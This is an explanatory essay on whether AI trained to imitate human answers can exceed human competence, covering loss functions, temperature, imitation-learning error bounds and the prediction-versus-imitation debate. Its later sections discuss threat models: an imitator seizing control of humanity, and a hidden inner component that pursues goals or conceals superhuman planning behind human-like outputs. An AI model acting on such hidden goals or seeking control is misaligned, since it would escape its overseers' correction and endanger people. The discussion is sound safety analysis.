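# Whether an AI trained only to imitate human answers stays within human competence, and how inductive bias decides what it does beyond its training range

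## Imitation learning and what it means to exceed human competence

Imitation learning trains a machine-learning model only to reproduce records of what people said or did. The people behind the records are the demonstrators, and the trained model is the imitator. Developers begin training large language models this way, by having them predict text that people wrote. Many other systems also learn by imitation. Object-recognition software copies the labels that people gave to pictures, translation software copies human translators, and transcription software copies human transcribers. On those grounds, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, counted imitation as a dominant way of training models, though few researchers describe their work that way.

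A record of human answers shows what people answered, but doesn't mark which answers are correct. Whether this prevents an imitator from becoming better than its demonstrators depends on what the procedure trains the model to do and on what "better" means.

### The loss and where it is lowest

In the simplest setting the training data are pairs, each made of a question $x$ and the answer $y$ that some person gave. For any question the model assigns a probability $q(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer. After each pair the training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gave the recorded answer a low probability:

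$$\ell(x,y) = -\ln q(y \mid x)$$

Asked "What is the capital of Australia?", a half-trained model might give Canberra a probability of 0.5, Sydney 0.4 and Melbourne 0.1. (These numbers, like those in the worked examples below, are invented.) The loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, if the person in the record answered Canberra, and −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, if the person answered Melbourne. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss, which raises the probability of whatever the person said, right or wrong. Language models produce an answer as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the loss of an answer is the sum of the losses of its tokens.

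Over many records the quantity that matters is the average loss, the cross-entropy. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the share of people who give answer $y$. Then

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ln q(y \mid x)$$

Suppose that, when asked for the capital of Australia, 60% of people answer Canberra, 30% Sydney and 10% Melbourne. A model with exactly those probabilities has a cross-entropy of 0.90. A better-informed model, with 0.90 on Canberra, 0.07 on Sydney and 0.03 on Melbourne, has 1.21. A nearly certain one, with 0.98 on Canberra and 0.01 on each of the others, has 1.85. These models score worse as they put more probability on the correct answer, because 40% of the records contain a wrong answer and a confident model incurs a large loss on each of those.

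This holds for any question. The cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(p,q) = H(p,p) + \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

The first part depends only on how much people disagree, so no model can reduce it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from people's. Substituting $t = q/p$ into the inequality $\ln t \le t - 1$, which is an equality only at $t = 1$, shows that the divergence is never negative and is zero only when $q = p$ for every answer. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each answer, including wrong ones, as often as people do.

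Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) lists the logarithmic score as strictly proper, with the sign reversed because the paper treats it as a reward to maximise. The zero-one score is not strictly proper. It checks only whether the forecaster's top answer came up, so the model with 0.98 on Canberra and the model with 0.60 do equally well. Training pushes language models to copy people's exact error rates because developers chose a strictly proper loss.

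*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers a model trained to imitate several experts who each answer any given question equally often. If the model has unlimited data and can represent any function, the best it can learn is the plain average of the experts' answer distributions. When a reward function scores each answer for quality, the model's expected score is therefore the average of the experts' expected scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's. Zhang and colleagues note that this result may fail when some experts answer certain questions more often than others do.

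### Temperature

That result concerns a model whose answers come out in the proportions it learned. Its operator need not use it so. Before a model picks an answer it computes a raw score $z_y$ for each candidate, and a setting called temperature, written $\tau$, controls how the scores become probabilities:

$$q_\tau(y) = \frac{\exp(z_y/\tau)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(z_{y'}/\tau)}$$

A temperature of $\tau = 1$ leaves the model's learned probabilities unchanged, and lower values concentrate the output on the most probable answers. The model that matches the public on Australia's capital answers Canberra 60% of the time at temperature 1, about 78% at 0.5 and about 97% at 0.2. This improvement requires no retraining and no new information about Australia. If 60% of people had said Sydney instead, lowering the temperature to 0.2 would have made the model wrong about 97% of the time, so a low temperature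 helps only when the most common answer is a good one.

Experimental results match the theory for the unmodified setting. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on the writings of simulated experts who each knew a fixed share of the facts about a fictional world. The model's accuracy stayed near that share at temperature 1 and rose at lower temperatures.

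### The edge of the data

The loss is an average over questions in the data, so a kind of question that never occurs there adds nothing to it, whatever the model would answer. The training range is the kinds, lengths and difficulties of question that the data contain. A model's behaviour outside that range is extrapolation. Abreu and colleagues make a similar distinction mathematically, based on whether a test question has any chance of appearing under the training distribution. Zhang and colleagues assume in their theory that every possible input has some chance of appearing, which rules out extrapolation.

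In practice, it is often unclear whether an input is outside the training range. Zhang and colleagues point out that most chess positions after about move 15 are new to a model trained on games, because there are so many possible games. Yet such a position may closely resemble thousands in the data. "Outside the training range" therefore has to mean different from the data in kind, length or difficulty, and people can disagree about what counts as different.

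Suppose the data contain sums of numbers with up to three digits, and that people get 2% of them wrong. One rule that fits is to add correctly and then make an error 2% of the time, however long the numbers are. Another is to make errors 2% of the time up to three digits and more often beyond that, as a tiring person would. Both rules have the same loss on the data, but on ten-digit sums a model that learned the first would outperform people, while one that learned the second would fail roughly where they do. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it settle on one such rule when both fit equally well. Gordon and DesJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the examples. Formal accounts of inductive bias try to predict which rule a given learner will settle on.

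### Four standards of "superhuman"

In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Tom Cunningham (2023) sets out four standards for exceeding human competence: a model could be better than a typical person, a committee, the best individual, or whoever is best on each separate question. For a question $x$, $a(x)$ is the correct answer, $\bar a(x)$ is the model's answer and $\hat a_i(x)$ is the answer of person $i$ out of $m$ people. All answers are numbers, and $E$ is the average over questions. The model's error is $E[(a-\bar a)^2]$, and each standard sets a different upper limit on it.

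- **Weak**, the average person's error: $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$
- **Medium**, the error of the people's average answer: $E\big[(a-\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \hat a_i)^2\big]$
- **Strong**, the error of the best single person: $\min_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$
- **Super-strong**, the error of the closest person on each question: $E\big[\min_i (a-\hat a_i)^2\big]$

Cunningham's original formulas contain two slips: a division by $n$ where the sum runs over $m$ people, and a missing absolute value in the last standard. The versions above correct both to match what he evidently meant.

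Suppose three people guess how many marbles there are in each of four jars.

| | Correct number | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average guess | Closest guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jar 1 | 20 | 20 | 26 | 23 | 23 | 20 |
| Jar 2 | 30 | 32 | 37 | 27 | 32 | 32 |
| Jar 3 | 40 | 42 | 40 | 44 | 42 | 40 |
| Jar 4 | 50 | 52 | 56 | 51 | 53 | 51 |
| Mean squared error | | 3 | 30.25 | 8.75 | 6.5 | 1.25 |

The threshold for the weak standard is 14, the average of the three individual errors. The thresholds for the medium, strong and super-strong standards are 6.5, 3 (Ana's error) and 1.25. A model with an error of 10 is superhuman only in the weak sense. A model with an error of 5 also meets the medium standard, one with an error of 2 also meets the strong standard, and one with an error of 1 meets all four.

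Cunningham notes that the medium and strong standards cannot be ranked in general, despite their names, because the best person may do better or worse than the average answer. If two people guess 8 and 12 and the truth is 10, their average is exactly right while each of them is off by 2. In that case, a model could match the closest person on every question, and so count as super-strong, but still be less accurate than the average of the two guesses.

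The table also shows how well a perfect imitator of Ana, Ben and Carla would do. If it gave one of their three answers at random for each jar, its expected error would be 14, exactly the threshold for the weak standard. If it gave the mean of its learned distribution, its error would be 6.5, which meets the medium standard but is still worse than Ana's. Cunningham thinks imitation can easily meet the first three standards by cancelling noise and pooling expertise. He thinks the super-strong standard needs something more, and it comes up in the five mechanisms by which he argues that imitators can surpass their sources.

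Zhang and colleagues define transcendence as achieving a higher expected reward than the best expert in the data. This is close to the strong standard, but it uses reward instead of squared error and requires a strict inequality. Abreu and colleagues also test models on questions that no single expert can answer, which is close to the super-strong standard.

Whether a model exceeds human competence depends on which humans we compare it with. A chess model that outplays every amateur in its training data may still lose to any professional, so transcending its demonstrators does not show that it surpasses all humans. It also depends on how we establish the correct answer. For some tasks, human judgement defines it. A sentence means roughly what competent readers take it to mean, so Cunningham argues that it is hard to see how a model could be superhuman in the super-strong sense on such tasks.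 Other tasks have a correct answer independent of human opinion, but the test uses human labels anyway. If every labeller missed a dog in a photograph, the test would mark a model wrong for spotting it.

### What training rewards, what a model acquires, what it shows

Whether an imitator stops at the human level involves three questions that can have different answers: what the training objective rewards, what ability the model acquires, and what ability it displays. The mathematics above shows that, on familiar questions, the model that answers as people do gets the lowest loss. Acquired ability is what the computations stored in the model's parameters could produce under some prompt or some way of using them. Displayed ability is the quality of the model's answers under a particular prompt and particular settings. These two abilities can differ, since lowering the temperature can improve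 a model's answers without changing its parameters.

Cunningham gives an example in which a model's answer depends on how the prompt is worded. Suppose the model's training text includes many astronomical observations, and they follow a pattern no astronomer has noticed. In that text, the question "where will Venus be on June the 16th?" is followed by a person's answer, so a good prediction reproduces human astronomy, including its mistakes. The phrase "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be" is followed by a measurement, so a good prediction has to give Venus's actual position. If the model has learned the hidden pattern, it should answer the two prompts differently, and only its answer to the second would show what it has learned beyond human knowledge. If asked directly whether the observations contain a pattern, it should answer as a scientist of the day would, that none is known.

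The case is hypothetical, and Cunningham knew of no clear instance of a language model outdoing people in this way. But it shows how a poor answer can mislead: a tester who used only the first prompt would conclude that the model had learned no more than astronomers know. The example also depends on text that records the world directly. Real training text includes some of this, but the question-and-answer setting leaves it out. A model that predicts such text well has learned about more than people's opinions.

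### Imitation and training on rewards

A different kind of training scores the model's own answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and its objective for a single question is the expected reward

$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$. If Canberra earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the model that matches the public scores 0.6, and the highest score goes to a model that always answers Canberra. How often people say Sydney no longer enters into it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used training of this sort for its R1 model, with rewards for correct answers in place of reasoning examples that people had selected, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Game programs that learn by playing against themselves belong here as well. They observe directly whether they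 have won, so their victories over human champions are no evidence about what imitation can do.

Training can involve people without being imitative. Developers often pay people to write example answers to sample requests and then fine-tune a language model on them, which means continuing its training on this smaller set. Cunningham counts this as imitation that gives more weight to one group of demonstrators. He suggests it may make the model less apt to draw on what specialists wrote elsewhere, because the paid writers are seldom experts. Developers also collect people's ratings of a model's answers and reward the model for answers that people would rate highly. This is not imitation, because the target is what people approve of, and people can recognise a good summary or a persuasive paragraph that they could not have written.

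Deployed assistants have usually been trained both to imitate people and to earn rewards. When one of them outperforms experts, the result alone doesn't show how much of its ability came from each kind of training. The question therefore applies most directly to base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet trained on rewards or ratings, and to models fine-tuned only on demonstrations. The source of those demonstrations also matters. A model fine-tuned on the output of a reward-trained system is still an imitator, but it imitates a program, and it may exceed people just by matching that program.

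## When an imitator can be proved to stay close to the people it copies

The loss is lowest when a model answers exactly as people do, but a model trained on a finite set of records only comes close to doing so. The best argument that an imitator stays within human competence rests on proofs of how close it comes. These proofs matter most for long tasks, such as driving a car or writing an essay, where each action changes the situation the imitator faces next.

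### Errors that compound

Behavioural cloning is the question-and-answer training described in the previous section, with situations as the questions and a demonstrator's actions as the answers. It treats each situation-action pair as a separate example. Text prediction is a special case in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

The pairs are not really separate, though. Recordings of a good driver show few cars halfway off the road. An imitator that drifts a little reaches positions that its data lack, errs more often there, and drifts further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose the task has $T$ steps, each bad step costs 1, and the imitator errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step as long as it stays in situations the demonstrator would have reached. In the worst case it never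 recovers from its first error and every later step is bad too. An error at step $t$ then costs $T-t+1$, so the expected cost is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\le \varepsilon T^2$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the sum is about 5 and the simpler limit $\varepsilon T^2$ is 10, out of a possible 100. If each error affected only its own step, the expected total would be $\varepsilon T$, or 0.1.

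The quadratic growth does occur in some environments, including one with only three states. Ross and Bagnell reduced it to order $\varepsilon T$ by training over several rounds in which control passes gradually from the demonstrator to the model. They tried the approach on a racing game and on Mario Bros. The better bound requires an environment where mistakes are easy to correct and a demonstrator who stays available during training. Most of the people whose text trains a language model are not available during its training.

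### A bound that does not grow with length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, traced much of the problem to the choice of loss. The older analysis counted wrong actions. It used the recordings to bound the error rate per step, then multiplied that bound by $T$, because an error could come at any step, and again by the harm one error could do, which could itself be as large as $T$. Foster and colleagues instead analysed the logarithmic loss, which language models use, and showed that the same amount of data bounds the chance of any departure from the demonstrator in the whole episode, which removes one factor of $T$.

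The proof uses a symmetry between the imitator and the demonstrator. The chance that the two would act differently somewhere along a path is the same whether the demonstrator or the imitator produced the path. The imitator's accuracy on the recordings therefore carries over to its own runs without loss.

Let $J$ be the expected total reward, $R$ the largest possible total, $n$ the number of recorded episodes and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies (rules for choosing actions) that the model could learn. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the imitator $\hat\pi$ falls short of the demonstrator $\pi^*$ by no more than

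$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidates, 10,000 episodes, $\delta = 0.01$, and 100 steps worth up to one point each, the limit is about 1.5 points out of 100. For 1,000 steps it is about 15 out of 1,000, the same share. The older bound, leaving out its constant, gives 18 points for 100 steps and 1,840 for 1,000 steps, and the second figure rules nothing out because only 1,000 points are available.

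The result depends on conditions that human text meets only in part. The candidates must include the demonstrator's actual policy, an assumption called realisability. The model must use the same parameters at every step, as the transformers behind language models do. With separate parameters for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with $T$, which restores the factor of $T$ that the result had removed. The demonstrator must also be deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same situation, which people don't do. For demonstrators who vary, Foster and colleagues proved that the shortfall generally shrinks only with $1/\sqrt{n}$, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times the data. If reward also accrues at every step, the number of episodes needed can grow with $T^2$ again, whatever the algorithm. If the total reward is fixed, as when an essay gets a single mark, length still makes no difference.

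Experiments tested imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with reward-trained programs as the demonstrators. The imitators did no worse as tasks got longer, and on the Atari game they did slightly better. The results for text generation were mostly similar but less clear.

### From a floor to a ceiling

These limits concern how much worse than the demonstrator an imitator can be. A ceiling needs a limit on how much better it can be, and the same mathematics provides one. Foster and colleagues bound the Hellinger distance $D$ between the imitator's and the demonstrator's distributions over whole episodes:

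$$D^2\le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

This holds even for demonstrators who vary. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that for any score $r$ between 0 and 1, the imitator's expected score is at least the demonstrator's minus $D$. Since $1-r$ also lies between 0 and 1, the same inequality applies to it, so the imitator's expected score under $r$ is also at most the demonstrator's plus $D$.

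In the example above, $D$ is at most about 0.06. If the demonstrators solve 60% of problems, the imitator solves between 54% and 66%. With a million records instead of 10,000, the range narrows to between 59.4% and 60.6%. Better data collection and more data push the imitator towards human performance from both above and below. This is the closest behavioural cloning comes to a proof of a human ceiling.

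The bound covers a model that samples from the distribution it learned, but not one run at a lower temperature, which changes the distribution. The bound is also an average over the training questions. In the example, a model could satisfy the bound and still answer completely unlike people on a type of question that makes up one in a thousand of the records. On a type that never occurs, such as the ten-digit sums in the previous section, it could give any answer.

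For the same reason, averages protect poorly against rare disasters. With $D$ at 0.06, an action that no demonstrator would take could still occur in as many as one episode in 270.

### When no candidate matches the demonstrator

Realisability is a strong assumption for models of people. Rohatgi and colleagues give the example of a model with limited capacity representing all the text on the internet. They show that when the best candidate is at a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the demonstrator, ordinary next-token prediction can end up at a squared distance of order $\varepsilon^2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. If $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0001 and the text runs to 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.1, a thousand times the best candidate's squared distance. So compounding errors return, though the proof is for constructed problems and doesn't establish that every language model has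 this problem.

One statistical estimator keeps its error within a constant multiple of the best candidate's at any length, but the optimisation it requires is too demanding to be practical. Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that any objective that sums a separate loss for each token has error that grows with $T$ in the worst case. For a simplified class of language models, they showed that no fast algorithm can do much better, given a standard assumption from cryptography. This weakens the guarantee that an imitator will be neither much better nor much worse than the people it copies. In practice, compounding errors tend to make text worse, so the imitator is more likely to fall below human competence than to exceed it.

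Christiano's *Against mimicry* had made the related point that when a system cannot match its target, the outcome depends on how it approximates the target. The fallback he found most sensible was to maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. That reintroduces a reward, and the proofs above do not cover a model trained that way.

### An imitator that asks for help

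Behavioural cloning stops learning when training ends, but the imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) can consult its demonstrator at any time. Earlier proofs assumed that the environment restarts, so mistakes do no lasting damage. Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption, and they don't require new situations to resemble old ones.

The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. At every step it does the following:

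1. It updates the weights using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the models it kept assigns to that action.
4. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability it asks the demonstrator to act instead.

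Suppose three models have weights of 0.7, 0.2995 and 0.0005, and $\alpha$ is 0.001. The imitator drops the third, because 0.0005 is less than 0.001 times the total. The other two disagree about what a driver would do:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Imitator acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ask the driver | | | 0.2 |

If Model 1 is true, the car brakes with total probability 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64 and steers with probability 0.36. As long as the true model is on the list, the imitator never takes an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. When the times it asks are included, each action is at most $1+q$ times as likely as under the demonstrator, where $q$ is the probability of asking. An action the demonstrator would never take therefore has probability zero, whether it would be brilliant or disastrous.

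These factors multiply over a long run, so the guarantee needs $q$ to shrink. Cohen and colleagues proved that it does. If $w$ is the prior weight of the true model and $|A|$ the number of actions, then

$$E\Big[\sum_t q_t^3\Big]\le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

The sum over an endless run is finite, so the imitator asks less and less often. They also proved that the true model stays on the list forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. The main theorem follows from these results. As the probability of an event when the demonstrator acts the whole time goes to zero, so does the probability that the event occurs under the imitator while the true model remains on the list. The theorem assumes that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

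The paper's example is a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients based on four yes-or-no features. The imitator has 531,441 models of how she chooses. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which call for a recommendation, it consulted her an average of about 487 times per run across 20 runs. A client quits when the recommendations clearly don't match their preferences, and none did.

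The proven numbers are far weaker. For two actions, 100 steps, $w = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the theorem's limit on the probability of a bad event falls below 100% only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than about 1 in $10^{74{,}000}$. The true model also has up to a 1% chance of dropping off the list, in which case no guarantee applies. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces that chance but allows many more queries. Much of this weakness may come from the proof. For the travel agent, if all models start with equal weight, the formula limits the sum of cubed query probabilities to about $2\times10^{50}$, whereas 487 queries imply a sum below about 500. Cohen and colleagues say they do not know whether a better rate is possible.

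The discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the result, was mainly about how many queries a realistic version would need. Christiano described a case with $N$ models, one of them true, and $N$ decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the false models predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, one false model predicts something different from the rest. The imitator must ask every time, so the number of queries grows like $1/w$, and $w$ is tiny for a model as detailed as a person. Cohen accepted the arithmetic but thought the case far-fetched. He expected most false models of a person to fail early and in large groups, and each such failure would raise the weight of the true one.

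Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, sketched a rule that needs fewer queries when demonstrators always act the same way in the same situation. Suppose that models which would deliberately cause harm have a combined prior weight of at most $m$. The imitator then needs to ask only when the surviving models on the two sides of a choice differ in weight by no more than $m$, which takes roughly $\ln(1/m) + m/w$ queries. With $m = 0.01$ and $w = 0.0001$, that is about 105 queries, compared with 10,000 for $1/w$. Christiano agreed that this solved the problem for that kind of demonstrator, but he gave a significant probability to $m/w$ being $2^{100}$ or more. He also argued that training a neural network resembles a search for one good model, and that running many rival models at once could take far too much computation. He added that if many such systems met the same unfamiliar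 situation, they might all stop and wait for people at the same time.

Later work also has the agent ask a mentor for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) assigns each step a probability of avoiding catastrophe and has the agent maximise the product of these probabilities. At 0.999 per step, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 100 steps is only about 90%. The aim is an agent that does nearly as well as its mentor over time while the rate at which it asks for help falls to zero. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue that keeping a reward-trained agent close to an ordinary Bayesian imitator, which does not ask for help, does not reliably control the agent.

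All these schemes rely on the person knowing what to do when asked. Asking for help removes the need to assume that test questions resemble training questions, but it adds little if the person is as unsure as the imitator.

### Imitation as a route to safe AI

If imitators stay near human level, that could be an advantage. In his 2019 post *Just Imitate Humans?*, Michael Cohen asked whether imitators alone could keep anyone from building a dangerous AI. He proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them text, images and video, and recording what they typed. A learner would pick the most probable model of the household's behaviour and stop updating it once it had enough data. The operators would then run many copies of the model, each thinking much faster than a person. Each copy would have ordinary human competence, so the copies would outperform people only through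 speed and numbers. Cohen suggested tasks such as monitoring computers, writing code and managing other copies.

Commenters doubted that this could arrive in time. They argued that copying a person accurately enough to be safe means learning many details that don't help with the task, while a dangerous reward-trained system could ignore most of them. Cohen replied that a system trying to take over the world would also need a good model of how people reason strategically. The training range also had a gap, because fast copies would read things that the household never had time to read, and nobody would have shown them how a person behaves after reading them. Cohen withdrew his suggestion that the copies could learn new skills from textbooks. He also described a version that defers to the household whenever it expects to learn enough from the answer, an early form of the imitator he later analysed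 with Hutter and Nanda.

Cohen and Hutter give the general argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let people die out would therefore be a very bad imitation, easy to distinguish from a human. Advanced imitators will probably imitate well. Cohen and Hutter say that anyone who predicts the opposite should carefully defend every step of their argument.

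This argument is good for familiar situations but weaker for situations that no demonstrator has been in. Nobody in the records ever had the power to take over the world, so the records contain no examples of people declining to use it, and what an imitator would do with such power depends on extrapolation. An imitator with ordinary human ability would be unlikely to gain that power, but this reply assumes that imitation keeps an AI within human competence.

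The theorems cannot establish that assumption, because they compare only the probabilities of actions. A chess program that finds the best move but plays an amateur's move instead can imitate amateurs exactly as closely as a program that can play no better than they do. Most of the six opposing arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer concern a hidden part of the model like this, which might direct its behaviour towards other goals. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, for example, David Krueger argues that a learner may acquire superhuman planning because it is simpler than human planning. Cohen answers that the demonstrators' observed behaviour would quickly rule out such planners.

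Another of the six comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. He argues that very good prediction may require deciding what to think about next, so the model may contain a part that pursues accuracy as a goal. That part might seek control over humanity, because such control is useful for most goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part's choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to. The simplest explanation that fits this experience is that its actions affect nothing outside that computation, and a part that believed this would see no way to act on the world. This reply addresses only what such a part would try to do. The model could still contain one, and it could be more capable than the people whose answers it helps predict.

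## Why predicting people can take more ability than being one of them

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting what someone will write can be much harder than writing it, so a model trained on human text may need abilities that people lack, contrary to a common assumption. (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models.) If he is right, this training could favour a hidden part of the model that is more capable than any of the writers.

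### Products and their factors

Suppose a web page lists triples of numbers, each a product of two primes followed by the primes themselves, such as 3233, 53, 61. The writer chose 53 and 61 and multiplied them, which takes a minute with a pencil. A model reading from left to right processes 3233 first, and has to factorise it to give 53 a high probability. A patient person can do that for a four-digit number. When the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply them almost instantly. But no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in any practical time, and widely used encryption depends on that difficulty.

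The loss is still lowest when the model answers as people do. Only one continuation can follow the product, so any loss on the factors comes from the model's failure to predict them. To match the writer, the model must be able to factor the product, which the writer didn't need to do and may not have been able to do.

Yudkowsky's next example is a hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse. If a page prints the code before the text, predicting the text means reversing the hash. He also points out that authors can spend hours or days on a passage, while a model has to predict each token in a fixed number of computation steps, limited by its layers. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes detailed knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who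 plays a character's errors without being as error-prone as the character.

### Text as a record of the world

Arithmetic determines the factors on that page, whatever the writer believes. Much other text depends on something outside its author, as in Cunningham's example of Venus. The results section of a scientific paper contains measurements, and a news story reports events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the idea that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes in the world that produced it.

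Cunningham's pattern in the sky was imaginary, but *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* uses a historical case. The page is on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe made nightly records of the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler later used those records to discover that planets move in ellipses, which Brahe never worked out. A hypothetical model is trained only on text written up to 1601 and has to predict each entry in Brahe's journal. Mars usually drifts in one direction against the stars, but sometimes it appears to turn round and move backwards for a while. A model that predicts the turn gets a lower loss than one that doesn't, even if no astronomer of the time could have predicted the date.

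A low loss on the journal would not prove that the model had discovered Kepler's ellipses, because repeating patterns fitted to past entries might predict most new ones well without any law of motion. According to the page, models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics, and its claim is only that this kind of training could in principle produce models that surpass people.

Chess is an example closer to real training data. Many of the games posted online are between engines, programs such as Stockfish that play far better than any person. Even if a person uploaded the moves, predicting them accurately takes chess ability at the engine's level. But the engine is the demonstrator here, so a model that predicted its moves perfectly would only equal it. A model predicting Brahe's journal is not limited to Brahe's ability, because the planets determined what he wrote.

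### What a real model learns from a hard task

None of these examples shows that a model will acquire the ability it describes. Christiano, replying under Yudkowsky's post, agreed that GPT is best thought of as a predictor and that it would become much smarter than people in the limit. But he thought a task's difficulty means little when a model is nowhere near perfect at it. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factorising large numbers. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Yet a program that wins a third of its games has done nothing remarkable. Christiano thought that reaching GPT-4's actual loss was probably much easier than matching people at what people do.

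Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, ran an experiment very close to the example with primes. They generated 100 million strings, each containing two primes below 100,000 followed by their product. They trained one model with about 400 million parameters to predict the strings forwards, and an identical model to predict them backwards. The backward model therefore had to predict the larger prime from the product.

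The backward model's loss on the larger prime was 8.41, and the lowest possible loss without any information from the product is 8.98. The product therefore reduced the loss by only 0.57, or less than one bit, even though it completely determines the answer. Dividing the product by each of the 9,592 primes below 100,000 would have solved every case. Once the backward model was also given the larger prime, it predicted the smaller one almost perfectly. The forward model had the easy direction but still didn't fully learn to multiply. Its loss on the product was 4.55, while perfect multiplication would give zero.

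One reason to expect so little from ordinary training text is how rarely such problems occur. Suppose that one token in ten million requires a factorisation, and that solving it saves 60 bits, the cost of picking out one candidate from about $10^{18}$ equally likely ones. The average loss then falls by

$$\frac{60}{10{,}000{,}000}=0.000006 \text{ bits per token}$$

For comparison, Papadopoulos and colleagues' English model had an average loss of about 4.2 bits per token. If a skill such as keeping track of which character in a story knows a secret reduces the loss by one bit on one token in a thousand, it lowers the average by 0.001 bits, about 170 times as much as the factorisation does.

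Over ten trillion tokens, the saving adds up to 60 million bits, far more than it takes to write down a simple factoring program. A learner that compared whole programs by their length and the bits they saved could find such a program worthwhile, if the program ran fast enough. Neural network training instead changes the parameters in small steps that each lower the loss a little, and half of a factoring method may not lower it at all. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore most plausible for abilities that help predict many kinds of text and that a model can acquire gradually.

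The order of information in a text affects how well models learn it. Papadopoulos and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text, forwards and backwards. A perfect predictor would have the same total loss in both directions, but in their main comparison the backward model's loss was slightly higher, by 0.76% in English and 2.65% in French. They suggest that ordinary language, like the list of primes, contains relationships that are easier to compute in one direction than the other.

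Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objected to Yudkowsky's claim that GPTs face a harder task than being human. Part of a brain's task is to predict its sensory input, and doing this perfectly would also take unlimited ability. A physicist studying particle collisions, for instance, needs a model of what the detectors will show. People and language models both have to allocate limited computing power. Kulveit pointed out that some people try to predict lottery numbers, which tells you very little about their ability.

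He applied the same reasoning to human error. Some errors are random and would be about as hard to predict as the lottery. Others are systematic, and often the easiest way to predict one is to go through the same faulty reasoning, which would make a model more like the character than the actress.

In the LessWrong comments on *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, Yudkowsky said he had been answering people who thought that training on human text could not make an AI smarter than the text. He agreed that perfect prediction would be no harder than perfectly doing the tasks humans evolved for. One commenter saw no reason to think that existing designs, with realistic amounts of data and computing power, could ever come close to perfect prediction. Others replied that Yudkowsky had argued against a human-level ceiling but had not claimed that any particular model would pass it.

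That narrower claim is sound. Yudkowsky's further conclusion, that GPTs probably don't think as people do, is less secure. A later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that this conclusion depends on whether the training task is different, not on whether it is harder. The reviewer also called the whole question academic by 2024, since developers were adding other kinds of training.

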